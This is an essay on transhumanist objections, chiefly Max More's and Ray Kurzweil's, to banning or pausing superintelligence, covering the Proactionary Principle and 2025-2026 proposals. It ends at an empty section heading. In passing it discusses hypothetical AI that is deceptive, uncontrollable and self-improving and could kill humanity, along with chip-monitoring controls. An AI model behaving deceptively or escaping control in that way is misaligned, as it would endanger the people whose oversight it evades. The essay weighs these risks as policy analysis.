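# Transhumanist arguments that giving up superintelligence would be a loss to civilization

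## What giving up superintelligence means, and how the dispute began

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human life and intelligence. It became an organized movement in the late 1980s. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and a few allies started the magazine *Extropy*. The Extropy Institute grew out of the magazine, as did Extropianism, an early and strongly pro-technology form of transhumanism. A second organization, the World Transhumanist Association, followed in 1998 and later renamed itself Humanity+.

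Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Transhumanists hope that, as a tool, it would find cures for disease and aging that might otherwise take human researchers centuries. They also hope that people could become superintelligent themselves by gradually joining their brains to computers. A ban on superintelligence can therefore look to them like a limit on what people may become, as well as on what companies may build.

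Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the research or development of a technology. Broad relinquishment covers a whole field, while fine-grained relinquishment covers only particular dangerous designs or practices. Transhumanists have argued against broad relinquishment since 2000, and it matters whether their arguments apply to renouncing superintelligence permanently, to delaying it, or to both.

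### Joy's case for relinquishment

The dispute began with *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay that March, called him "an unlikely prophet". Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conversation in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy came away thinking this might happen soon.

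Joy grouped together three technologies whose products might all copy themselves: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of atoms and molecules. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine can multiply after its maker has lost control of it. Joy also thought the new technologies would be much easier to get hold of than nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require little beyond knowledge, which companies were developing for profit, so a small group might one day do damage that once took a state.

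From genetics, Joy mainly feared a plague, released on purpose or by accident. From nanotechnology he feared "gray goo", tiny replicators that outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere. He discussed what people now call superintelligence under robotics. He thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030, and he borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of humans to the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years of North and South America joining. The more hopeful prospect of people moving their minds into machines did not reassure him either, because he doubted that the result would be human.

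Joy considered alternatives, but leaving Earth would abandon most of its people, and defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, seemed to him at least as dangerous as the threats. That left relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, made before the international convention of 1972. Enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and scientists and engineers would need a code of conduct and the courage to blow the whistle. He conceded that people would resist the "loss of privacy and freedom of action".

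Joy's proposal is vague about which technologies to give up and for how long. He wrote of "certain" technologies, and he allowed that rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He gave no end date and no conditions for resuming work on the technologies given up. His remark that some knowledge is "best forgone" sounds permanent, but he did not discuss whether anyone might one day reopen the question.

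### More's reply

More replied in May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He took Joy to be asking the world to give up all three fields and every related one. That is broader than Joy's own wording, and More's reply is less persuasive against the narrower proposal.

More's practical objection was that the six billion people then alive would never all agree to forgo technologies that promised huge benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero". He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible developers would stop while hateful and authoritarian ones carried on. He therefore argued that open societies should speed up development and work on defenses. He allowed for voluntary, fine-grained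 relinquishment, an idea he credited to Kurzweil, who had written his own reply to Joy.

The claim about coercion is much less developed. More wrote that enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", and that in practice relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but he left the argument for this to a separate response. Joy had already accepted that some freedom would be lost, so the open questions were how much and whether losing it would make people any safer.

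More spent most of his effort on the moral objection. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little, while a disbeliever might lose everything. By this reasoning, relinquishment is worth it if the reduction in the probability of extinction, multiplied by how bad extinction would be, exceeds the benefits lost. Joy's case therefore needed a large reduction and small lost benefits, and More denied both. He expected that relinquishment would not reduce the probability of extinction, and would raise it if the only people who stopped were the responsible ones. He also counted among the losses everyone who would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He saw aging and death as a "serial extinction" that people excuse because it has always been with them.

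Neither man could back up his estimates. More's estimate of "practically zero" rests on one historical comparison and a view of human nature. His examples of lost benefits also vary in relevance. Implants that restore hearing, for instance, are a good reason not to abandon all of robotics and AI, but they have little to do with machines far smarter than any person.

More did have one argument that didn't depend on his being right about the odds. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice, because mere survival is not enough. The search for knowledge and the drive to get past existing limits also matter. This argument will not persuade a reader who puts safety first, and More seems to have known that, since he attributed the dispute partly to a difference in basic values.

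### Stopping for good and stopping for a while

Neither essay distinguishes permanent renunciation from a pause, which is meant to end after a set time or once stated conditions hold. The best-known call for a pause is the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked AI labs to stop for "at least 6 months" (quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

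More's reply does not distinguish between three losses a halt would cause: the lives and health of people now living, humanity's long-run potential, and the freedom that enforcement would take away. These losses grow at very different rates.

If superintelligence would bring cures, people now living start to lose as soon as the delay begins, and they lose more each year. For an eighty-year-old, a thirty-year pause is nearly the same as a permanent ban. The same pause would take away very little of humanity's long-run potential if humanity has many thousands of years ahead of it. But a permanent ban could take away most of what people or their successors might have become, an outcome that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts among the existential risks.

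The loss of freedom is harder to predict. It should last only as long as enforcement is needed, though inspectorates can remain after they are no longer needed. A long halt would probably also need heavier policing than a short one, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would gradually allow smaller groups to run dangerous projects.

More's practical objection also applies to pauses, because rivals would have to agree to them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a halt but accept a version of his point. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But a pause would require each party to give up less than a permanent ban would, so agreement may be somewhat easier to reach.

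### The bans proposed in 2025 and 2026

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence. Its backers include Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should not be lifted before there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

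That is a conditional ban, though its signatories describe it in conflicting ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The wording fits both descriptions, because it sets conditions that must be met before the prohibition may end but does not promise that it will end once they are met.

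The conditions for lifting the ban may be impossible to meet. Marketing AI Institute reports that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone can prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. If nobody can, the ban is effectively permanent. Ball's reasoning leads to a sanctioned institution building it, which would give the technology to governments that already have armies and police. I don't think the objection is decisive, because the signatories ask for consensus, which is less than proof.

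Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want a conditional ban. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they share much of the transhumanist hope. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes for both of them that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and he calls "now or never" a false choice. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article I of the draft is a flat prohibition, but the preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and take the book as their starting point, would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say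 could take decades.

Most people who are now old or ill would die during a delay of decades. Yudkowsky answers that a rushed superintelligence would kill them anyway, and that they have better chances with ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools and brain preservation, though no one has yet revived a preserved human brain. His argument works if catastrophe is close to certain. It is weaker if the risk of extinction is 10 percent, which Scher and colleagues also call unacceptable, because a dying person might reasonably accept that risk, though nobody else has agreed to it.

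Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more. The agreement would ban the largest training runs, restrict some AI research, and forbid anyone to keep a cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect companies and laboratories far more than households. The limits on research come closer to what More feared. The notes to the draft treaty give a more hopeful account of his nuclear example. Four more countries did get the bomb, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with keeping the number down.

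Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an open-ended ban on superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, made the fuller case in June, proposing an international prohibition with neither an end date nor a condition for lifting it. One of the reasons given, that no technical solution is in sight, could no longer apply if somebody found one. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on September 23, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. ControlAI also drafted a British bill, and Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of Parliament's two houses back it and the government does not.

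An explicitly permanent ban on superintelligence is before the US Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Senator Sanders demanding an immediate "PAUSE" on advanced AI development and a permanent "BAN" on superintelligence. The bill that he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September contains both. The pause would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and the ban would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

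How much the bill would give up depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The permanent ban would therefore cover human-level AI, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that systems already in use have the traits the bill would outlaw. If that is right, More's complaint that useful technologies would be lost along with dangerous ones applies fairly well to this bill, though it went too far as a criticism of Joy's essay.

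## Max More's Proactionary Principle

More's reply to Joy addressed a single essay, but by 2004 he was working on a general rule, the Proactionary Principle, for deciding when a society may restrict a new technology. It requires decision-makers to count the losses from restriction as fully as those from innovation, and it puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict. More meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which appears in several versions in environmental treaties. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty about a harm is no reason to delay measures against it.

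### From the 2004 summit to the ten-part draft

Extropy Institute held its Vital Progress Summit in 2004, chaired by the futurist Natasha Vita-More. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More credited much of his first public draft to the summit's participants. Kurzweil, who later endorsed the principle, was among them. This draft, version 1.0, had seven parts, and its opening summary placed duties only on people proposing restrictions.

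By version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle*, dated July 29, 2005, the duties had expanded to cover anyone "considering whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies". That version also had new requirements for objective methods, openness and simplicity, and a duty to revisit decisions. The introduction refers to nine components, but the document lists ten.

That November, More posted an "almost-final" draft of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) to the Extropians' mailing list and asked for comments. It still had ten parts, since More had merged two of the old ones and added "Respect Tradeoffs", which would let people weigh risks and benefits for themselves wherever feasible.

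### More's case against precaution

More's main target was the Wingspread Declaration, a popular statement of the precautionary principle from the late 1990s. The declaration puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment. More argued instead that the burden "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures".

The reversal matters most when the evidence is poor. If a company can't show that its product is safe and its critics can't show that it is dangerous, Wingspread favors the critics and More's principle favors the company. Superintelligence is such a case because nobody has built one to test.

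More complained that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst result of acting and assume that nothing bad will come of refraining. In his view, they overlook natural dangers such as infection and famine, and spend money on hypothetical threats instead of proven ones. They also forget that restrictions can do harm. His example was campaigners who speculated that traces of pesticide might cause cancer, apparently without asking whether restricting pesticides would cause more of it. More gave no figures for this. He preferred the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk.

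These complaints apply much better to some versions of precaution than to others. The Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only "serious or irreversible damage" and refers to "cost-effective measures", so a government following it has to consider what a restriction would cost. Although More acknowledged these differences, he judged every version inadequate. He also claimed that widespread precaution in the past would have meant no chlorinated water, no electricity and no X-rays. This claim is plausible only for a rule that requires scientific proof that no harm will result. He quoted such a rule but did not name anyone who held it.

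His other examples were a chemical used on apples, genetically modified crops and medical biotechnology, and the 2005 text doesn't mention superintelligence. If one of those products proved harmful, the injuries would probably appear in some people or places first, and somebody could take it off the market. More's examples therefore give little guidance about a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

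### Applying the principle to a permanent ban

If Congress used the November 2005 draft to judge the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, the two sponsors would have to prove their case. They would need to estimate what would be lost under the ban, including any cures that superintelligence might have brought. They also could not treat the present as a safe baseline, because More wanted natural and technological risks treated alike, so that a death from cancer would count as much as a death caused by a machine.

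However, the ban's sponsors would not have to accept the largest estimate of the loss it would cause. More also told decision makers to consider "substituting other credible options", and ordinary medicine is one. The futurist David Wood argues on his blog, dw2, that researchers might defeat aging by extending existing biotechnology and AI. If so, society would lose only what superintelligence could add to those methods, or the years by which it would defeat aging sooner.

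The sponsors' best argument comes from proportionality. More allowed restrictions where a potential harm has "both significant probability and severity", and he discounted harms to which people could adapt. That discount wouldn't apply to extinction, but More never said how high a probability must be to count as significant. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which sounds significant. More could reply that nobody has established even 1 percent, and that the burden of proof is on the sponsors. Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is close to certain, could accept More's rule as written and still demand a ban.

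"Respect Tradeoffs" gives the ban's opponents only limited support. A patient can decide whether a hearing implant is worth the risk of surgery, but a company that builds a superintelligence decides for everyone whether the benefits are worth the risk. More also wanted decision makers to consider the interests of all affected parties, which is hard to reconcile with a few companies deciding alone.

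Only the duty to revisit separates a permanent ban from a pause. More wanted a trigger that would make decision makers reconsider "far enough in the future that conditions may have changed significantly". A later Congress can repeal any law, but a permanent ban doesn't require it to reconsider. A twenty-year moratorium with a scheduled review would satisfy More's requirement. The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence would come close, since it has conditions for ending but no date for checking them.

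The duty to revisit decisions also applies to decisions to permit a technology. If a government allows superintelligence and later changes its mind, the reversal matters only if people are still alive and in control.

### Irreversible harm

Max More advised decision makers choosing among protective measures to prioritize immediate threats over distant ones, known threats over hypothetical ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible impacts over transient ones. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence is hypothetical and uncertain, so it ranks low on most of these criteria, but it is also about as irreversible as a harm can be. More gave no weights for resolving this conflict.

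In the last item on the list, More also told decision makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats", but these are different instructions. A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a near-certain small one in expected value, which already multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so putting the more certain threat first counts its probability twice.

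One of the rankings has changed since 2005, when most people considered superintelligence a distant threat. Joy's date for intelligent robots, 2030, was 25 years away then and is about four years away now. Anyone who applied More's list in 2005 and set the danger aside as distant should apply it again.

More thought that people find out what a technology does by using it, and that a halt deprives them of the lessons. The deeper difficulty with his argument is that this "learning by acting", as he called it, works only when the people who make a mistake survive to correct it. His preferred remedies, compensation and repair, also require survivors, as does liability. Developers can still learn a good deal from weaker systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. One of the main disagreements between More and Yudkowsky is whether those lessons would carry over to a much more capable system.

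### Later readings of the principle

Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, argue that the proactionary and precautionary principles differ only in degree. More had compared new technologies to flowers, which people should allow to bloom and then inspect for infestation. On Holbrook and Briggle's reading, a precautionary policymaker would inspect the seeds before sowing them. But More never recommended acting in total ignorance, so both sides want some knowledge before acting and disagree about how much.

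Holbrook and Briggle also warn against treating either principle as a procedure for making decisions, because people with opposite aims can appeal to the same one. If precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, an environmentalist can use it to oppose a gas well that might pollute the water, and an investor, for whom the worst outcome is a poor return, can use it to support the well. Holbrook and Briggle see a risk that people will use principles to disguise decisions they have already made, but also think a principle can help people make their values explicit.

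The worked example supports them. Congress could use More's components to decide what to examine, but its verdict would depend on the probability of catastrophe and the value of the lost benefits, which it would have to find elsewhere. More's argument from aging could even be called precautionary, since he starts with a terrible outcome and demands action to prevent it.

The sociologist Steve Fuller asks more of people than More does. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, he says risk-taking is essential to human progress and contrasts governments that mainly protect people with a politics that would give priority to promoting them. He describes a proposal for research ships outside territorial waters, where volunteers could join experiments that ethics boards on land would refuse, and insists that all the results be public. Holbrook and Briggle add that Fuller wants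 a welfare state that rewards people for taking risks and protects them from the consequences.

Fuller's version would count against a pause nearly as much as against a permanent ban, because every year of waiting is a year without experiments. But his safeguards depend on volunteers who can consent and a state that survives to look after them. An essay published by the Lifeboat Foundation takes a similar view of risk and faults Bostrom for seeing existential risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Its author thinks a disaster that kills a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than extinction. Survivors could learn from such a disaster, but what they learned wouldn't justify so many deaths, and it is no reason to hurry.

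### More on AI, and Wood's reply

More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He argued that people worried about catastrophe should give more weight to how much better life could become, and he objected to regulation that forbids trial and error until somebody proves an innovation safe.

Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that More had offered a false choice between stopping advanced AI and rushing towards it. Wood compared humanity to travelers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river and can turn back, plunge in, or look for a place to build a bridge. Looking takes time, so the third option allows delay, but Wood does not want to give up the valley.

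More answered in the comments three days later that he had never argued for speed without safety. His essay had proposed holding the creators and users of AI liable for harm, along with other measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central Department of AI because he expected such agencies to serve their own interests or those of the companies they regulate, and he gave the American nuclear power regulator as an example. He was willing to accept some delay as a side effect of safety measures but did not propose it as a policy.

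Wood's second objection was to More's arithmetic. More had borrowed from the writer Rohit Krishnan a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving. If all eight must hold, and they are independent, their probabilities multiply. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, since it is about 0.4 percent if each condition is 50 percent likely and 43 percent if each is 90 percent likely. The method also misleads if the conditions tend to occur together, as deceptiveness and uncontrollability might.

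Wood thought the probabilities should be added, because AI could go wrong in several ways and any one of them might be enough to cause disaster. Four independent routes to disaster at 5 percent each combine to a risk of about 19 percent. But Wood also wrote that catastrophe would come from a combination of two or more adverse developments, which is not simple addition either. More admitted he had been uneasy about multiplying. He defended multiplying for the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone, and accepted Wood's approach for the wider range of AI risks.

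Wood's strongest point was his distinction between "harm", which is local and teaches people something, and "ruin", which is global. He would allow harm and regulate against ruin. More's answer about self-interested agencies gives a reason to distrust regulators, but it does not explain how liability would deter a company from a gamble if losing it would leave no courts to enforce that liability.

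In late 2025 More criticized the historical comparisons that people use to argue for a pause. His summary, in Reletter's listing for *Extropic Thoughts*, covers two: the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He wrote that both involved small, controllable systems and measurable risks, whereas AI is diffuse and "inherently uncertain". The criticism is fair, but a risk that nobody can measure may be large, and the lack of a measurement favors going ahead only if one already accepts More's view of the burden of proof.

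### The January 2026 debate

On January 9, 2026, More discussed superintelligence online with Yudkowsky, Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. All four had argued about such topics on the Extropians' mailing list around 2000. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had advertised an unscripted conversation in which More would speak for "progress guided by informed risk-taking". The Human+ AI Project, which organized the discussion, accuses Yudkowsky on its event page of treating speculation as prediction. It released an edited recording later that month.

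Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer supports the transhumanist side, reports that More argued that not using advanced AI was also dangerous, since aging will otherwise kill everyone now alive. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) says More called this an existential cost. "Existential" fits a permanent ban better than a pause, which would lead to many deaths but leave humanity its future. More also warned that a ban might require authoritarian control.

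More asked why many AIs with different training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to humans, would look the same to its victims as an AI with one. His reply counters the idea that complicated goals make an AI safe, but it does not show that rival AIs would fail to restrain each other or that none would be friendly.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to "black box" systems, whose makers cannot inspect how they work. He denied that a weak AI's good behavior is evidence of how a much smarter one would behave. If he is right, learning by acting loses most of its value. Sandberg took a middle position, favoring several imperfect safeguards so that one might catch what another missed. He conceded that even these would eventually fail.

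Yudkowsky had more hope for making people smarter. He imagined a hundred human minds running on computers, all "extremely paranoid", who would modify one member of the group and watch the results before going further. So even the participant who wanted a global halt described a very transhumanist route to superintelligence. He told the others that they differed in their predictions, not their values. More had attributed his dispute with Joy partly to values, but his disagreement with Yudkowsky seems to be mostly about the probability of catastrophe.

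According to Stellar Moments, More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. Even if he is right, that does not answer Yudkowsky, whose warning covered any black-box system, not just language models.

### Surges instead of a Singularity

More has long expected slower change than Kurzweil does. Kurzweil predicts a Singularity, a period in which technology, especially AI, advances so fast that it transforms human life. They discussed the idea in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). In 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), More objected that a Singularity seemed to require many technologies to take off together at the same pace. He thought a "Surge" or a series of Surges, which might trail off, was more likely.

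More returned to the subject in two essays in the summer of 2025. In *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* he argued that economic and other non-technical obstacles would slow AI's practical effects, and he questioned whether superintelligence would follow immediately from human-level AI. In *The Non-Singular Singularity* he distinguished several ideas that people conflate under the name "Singularity". In a line that a reader quoted in the comments, he asked whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter. The question is surprising from an opponent of relinquishment, because avoiding an intelligence explosion might mean holding back some kinds of AI research.

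If More is right that change will be slow, his principle is easier to defend, because people would have time to notice mistakes and correct them. But his case against a pause becomes weaker. Hospitals and companies would still be learning to use existing AI during the first years of a pause, so less would be lost in those years than if superintelligence were about to transform medicine. And if the cures are several surges away, many people who are old today would die before the cures arrived, with or without a pause.

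## Ray Kurzweil's case against broad relinquishment

Kurzweil expects the sudden transformation that More doubts, and has long predicted it for about 2045. He thinks only tyranny could prevent it. In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues against giving up any of the three fields that worried Joy, including strong AI, his term for artificial intelligence at the human level and beyond.

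Kurzweil argues that broad relinquishment would prolong disease and poverty. He expects strong AI to come from many small steps, each useful in itself, so there would be no single project to stop, and only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop them all. He also argues that a ban would drive the work underground and deprive defenders of their tools.

### From the reply to Joy to the book

Kurzweil first made many of these arguments in *Promise and Peril* (2000), his October reply to Joy. He asked whether anyone should tell cancer patients that researchers were giving up on new treatments because the same techniques might be used as weapons. He called relinquishment "economic suicide" and warned that terrorists would take over abandoned fields of research. He said little about AI. He asked how people could count on smarter robots to stay friendly, but left the question open.

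The book adds the totalitarian premise, an endorsement of More's Proactionary Principle and a few pages on strong AI. It also has a different target. By 2005 Joy was a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology, and had told Kurzweil by email that he never meant broad relinquishment, only limits on technologies "that are too dangerous". The two men agreed on more than their public debates suggested. That October, Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called it "extremely foolish" of the US government to publish the genome of the 1918 flu virus, and asked for international agreements to limit such publications.

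### Three levels of relinquishment

Kurzweil asks how much technology people should give up, and he rejects two answers. One is to renounce all technology, as Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted. The other is broad relinquishment, which means giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil's main example of someone who supports broad relinquishment is the environmentalist Bill McKibben. But he also reports that McKibben thinks people already have enough technology and that progress should end, which is closer to Kaczynski's position than to a ban on one field.

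Kurzweil accepts fine-grained relinquishment. His example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded to guide nanotechnology, against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He wants two exceptions, for a planetary "immune system" of defensive nanobots and for probes to other planetary systems. He also likes the "broadcast architecture", in which a device must fetch its copying instructions from a secure server, so its operators can stop it from multiplying.

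A ban on superintelligence is hard to classify under this scheme. Kurzweil would probably call it broad, since he thinks the whole field is heading toward strong AI. But the Foresight guideline forbids a field's most dangerous product and permits the rest, and a ban that left medical AI and other narrow tools alone would do the same. The Sanders and Casar bill is broader because it would also cover human-level AI.

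Kurzweil also approvingly quotes Kaczynski's claim that people cannot remove the bad parts of modern technology and keep the good ones. If that were strictly true, fine-grained relinquishment would be impossible too.

Kurzweil accepts that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" may sometimes be necessary. His model is the moratorium on gene splicing, which the biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg suggested because they feared someone might put genes for poisons into common germs. It lasted ten months, until the Asilomar conference of 1975 agreed on guidelines that required containment and banned some experiments. Kurzweil knew of no reported accidents in the thirty years that followed. He was less happy with a moratorium on transplanting animal organs into people, because patients were dying for lack of organs.

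### The cost of delay

Most of Kurzweil's evidence for the first premise concerns delay. He says activists had held up Golden Rice, the vitamin A crop that even Joy thought was probably good, for at least five years, while half a million children a year went blind for lack of the vitamin. He estimates that each year of delay in heart disease treatments leads to a million American deaths. Heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans in 2005, so even a perfect treatment could not have saved a million, but delaying a good one would still lead to a very large number of deaths.

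These examples work because the rice existed and the treatments were in trials or close to it. The harm from delaying superintelligence depends on how many cures it would find, and how much sooner it would find them than people using weaker AI would. Kurzweil estimates neither. His premise applies to a pause as well as to a permanent ban, but by the same reasoning he would also have to count the deaths that a premature superintelligence might cause.

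### Many small steps

Kurzweil expects the new technologies to come from "hundreds of small steps forward, each benign in itself". Doctors want to understand diseases of the brain, programmers want better algorithms, and everyone wants cheaper computers. He concludes that strong AI is "inevitable" and that it will quickly far surpass the human level.

No single project produced modern AI, but some of the steps toward it are much more conspicuous than others. Developers now make the most capable models in enormous training runs on specialized chips. Few companies can afford these runs, and a government could forbid the largest ones while permitting ordinary software, brain research and small models. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, wants something like this. Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) reports that he denies superintelligence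 is inevitable and calls for moratoriums to halt the growth of AI's computing power.

Cheaper computing would make such limits harder to enforce. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), estimates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. If prices kept falling at that rate, the amount of computing power that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would cost about $5,000 by 2034, down from about $500,000 in 2025. A treaty could slow the fall in prices by controlling chip factories, and inspectors could lower the limit. Even so, hardware limits look better suited to a pause of some years than to a permanent ban.

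### Can people lose what they cannot stop?

Kurzweil's first two premises seem to conflict, because nobody can lose superintelligence by renouncing it if it is certain to arrive. His remarks on Golden Rice suggest how he would reconcile them. He thinks genetically modified crops "will prevail" in the end, but that people suffer unnecessarily in the meantime. On this view, opponents can delay a technology but not prevent it.

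That makes the argument consistent but much narrower. An attempt at a permanent ban would only delay superintelligence, and the people harmed would be those who died waiting. The ban would not threaten humanity's long-run potential. Anyone who fears that civilization will forgo superintelligence forever has to give up the premise that it is inevitable.

Even the harm from delay is hard to reconcile with some of what Kurzweil wrote to promote the book. *Questions and Answers* claims that the wars of the twentieth century "had no effect on the law of accelerating returns", Kurzweil's name for the exponential improvement of information technology. He compares objections to stem cell research to stones in a stream that the water flows around, and thinks the controversy may even have sped up the search for alternatives. If two world wars could not slow the trend, a ten-year pause should not do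 much harm either.

A better version of his argument is a dilemma. A weak ban will fail, after delaying the work by some years and making it more dangerous, while a ban strong enough to succeed will require tyranny. This version assumes that enforcement must be either useless or totalitarian, but not that the technology is strictly inevitable.

### Whether enforcement needs tyranny

Kurzweil says that only "a worldwide totalitarian system" could stop progress "on all of these fronts", meaning biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain research and AI together. That is plausible, since such a ban would reach into most laboratories and hospitals. It doesn't follow that stopping only the most advanced AI would require such a system. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would limit some research, but otherwise it would mostly need inspectors to count chips.

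Kurzweil was willing to accept policing against germs and nanobots that was far more intrusive than data center inspections. He expected spying devices the size of dust particles. He also thought that once people had software running in their bodies and brains, the authorities would have a "legitimate need on occasion" to monitor it. He acknowledged that governments might abuse these powers and hoped for a middle road. If one is possible when the police can read the software in someone's brain, it should also be possible when they inspect a data center.

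The claim about underground work is more convincing for pathogens, which a few people could make in secret, than for AI models, which need a great deal of electricity and scarce chips. Terrorists could not easily hide a project of that size, although a state might. Kurzweil's evidence is that defenders have mostly contained computer viruses because knowledge of them is widespread, and he thinks restricting that knowledge would have made matters worse. Yet in the same year Kurzweil and Joy wanted to share the flu genome only with scientists who had "suitable security assurances". Presumably he thought open knowledge helped defenders against computer viruses but would help attackers in the case of flu, so the premise has to be tested separately for each technology.

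With superintelligence, it isn't clear that defenders have any tools that a ban would take away. In the *Questions and Answers*, Kurzweil says that protection from a pathological AI "would have to be a yet more intelligent AI". The questioner points out that this one might be unfriendly too. A ban would deprive defenders of something valuable only if somebody knew how to make the more intelligent AI friendly.

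Rivalry between companies and states is a more serious obstacle to a ban on superintelligence than the number of small steps toward it. The historian Michael Bess wants people to keep postponing such machines until they are provably safe. But he admits in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020) that the logic of arms races is hard to resist and that history suggests "we shouldn't bank on it".

The events of September 2026 support both halves of that view. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who considers the call dubious, reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Trump's Uninformed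 Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* that President Trump disliked the idea and wanted to press on and beat China.

If the companies meant what they signed, they keep going at least partly because their rivals do. A treaty could change that, but it would have to include China. After hosting a discussion between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Patel concluded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Americans should stop antagonizing China if they expect to need a global treaty.

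### Mark Miller's argument against a pause

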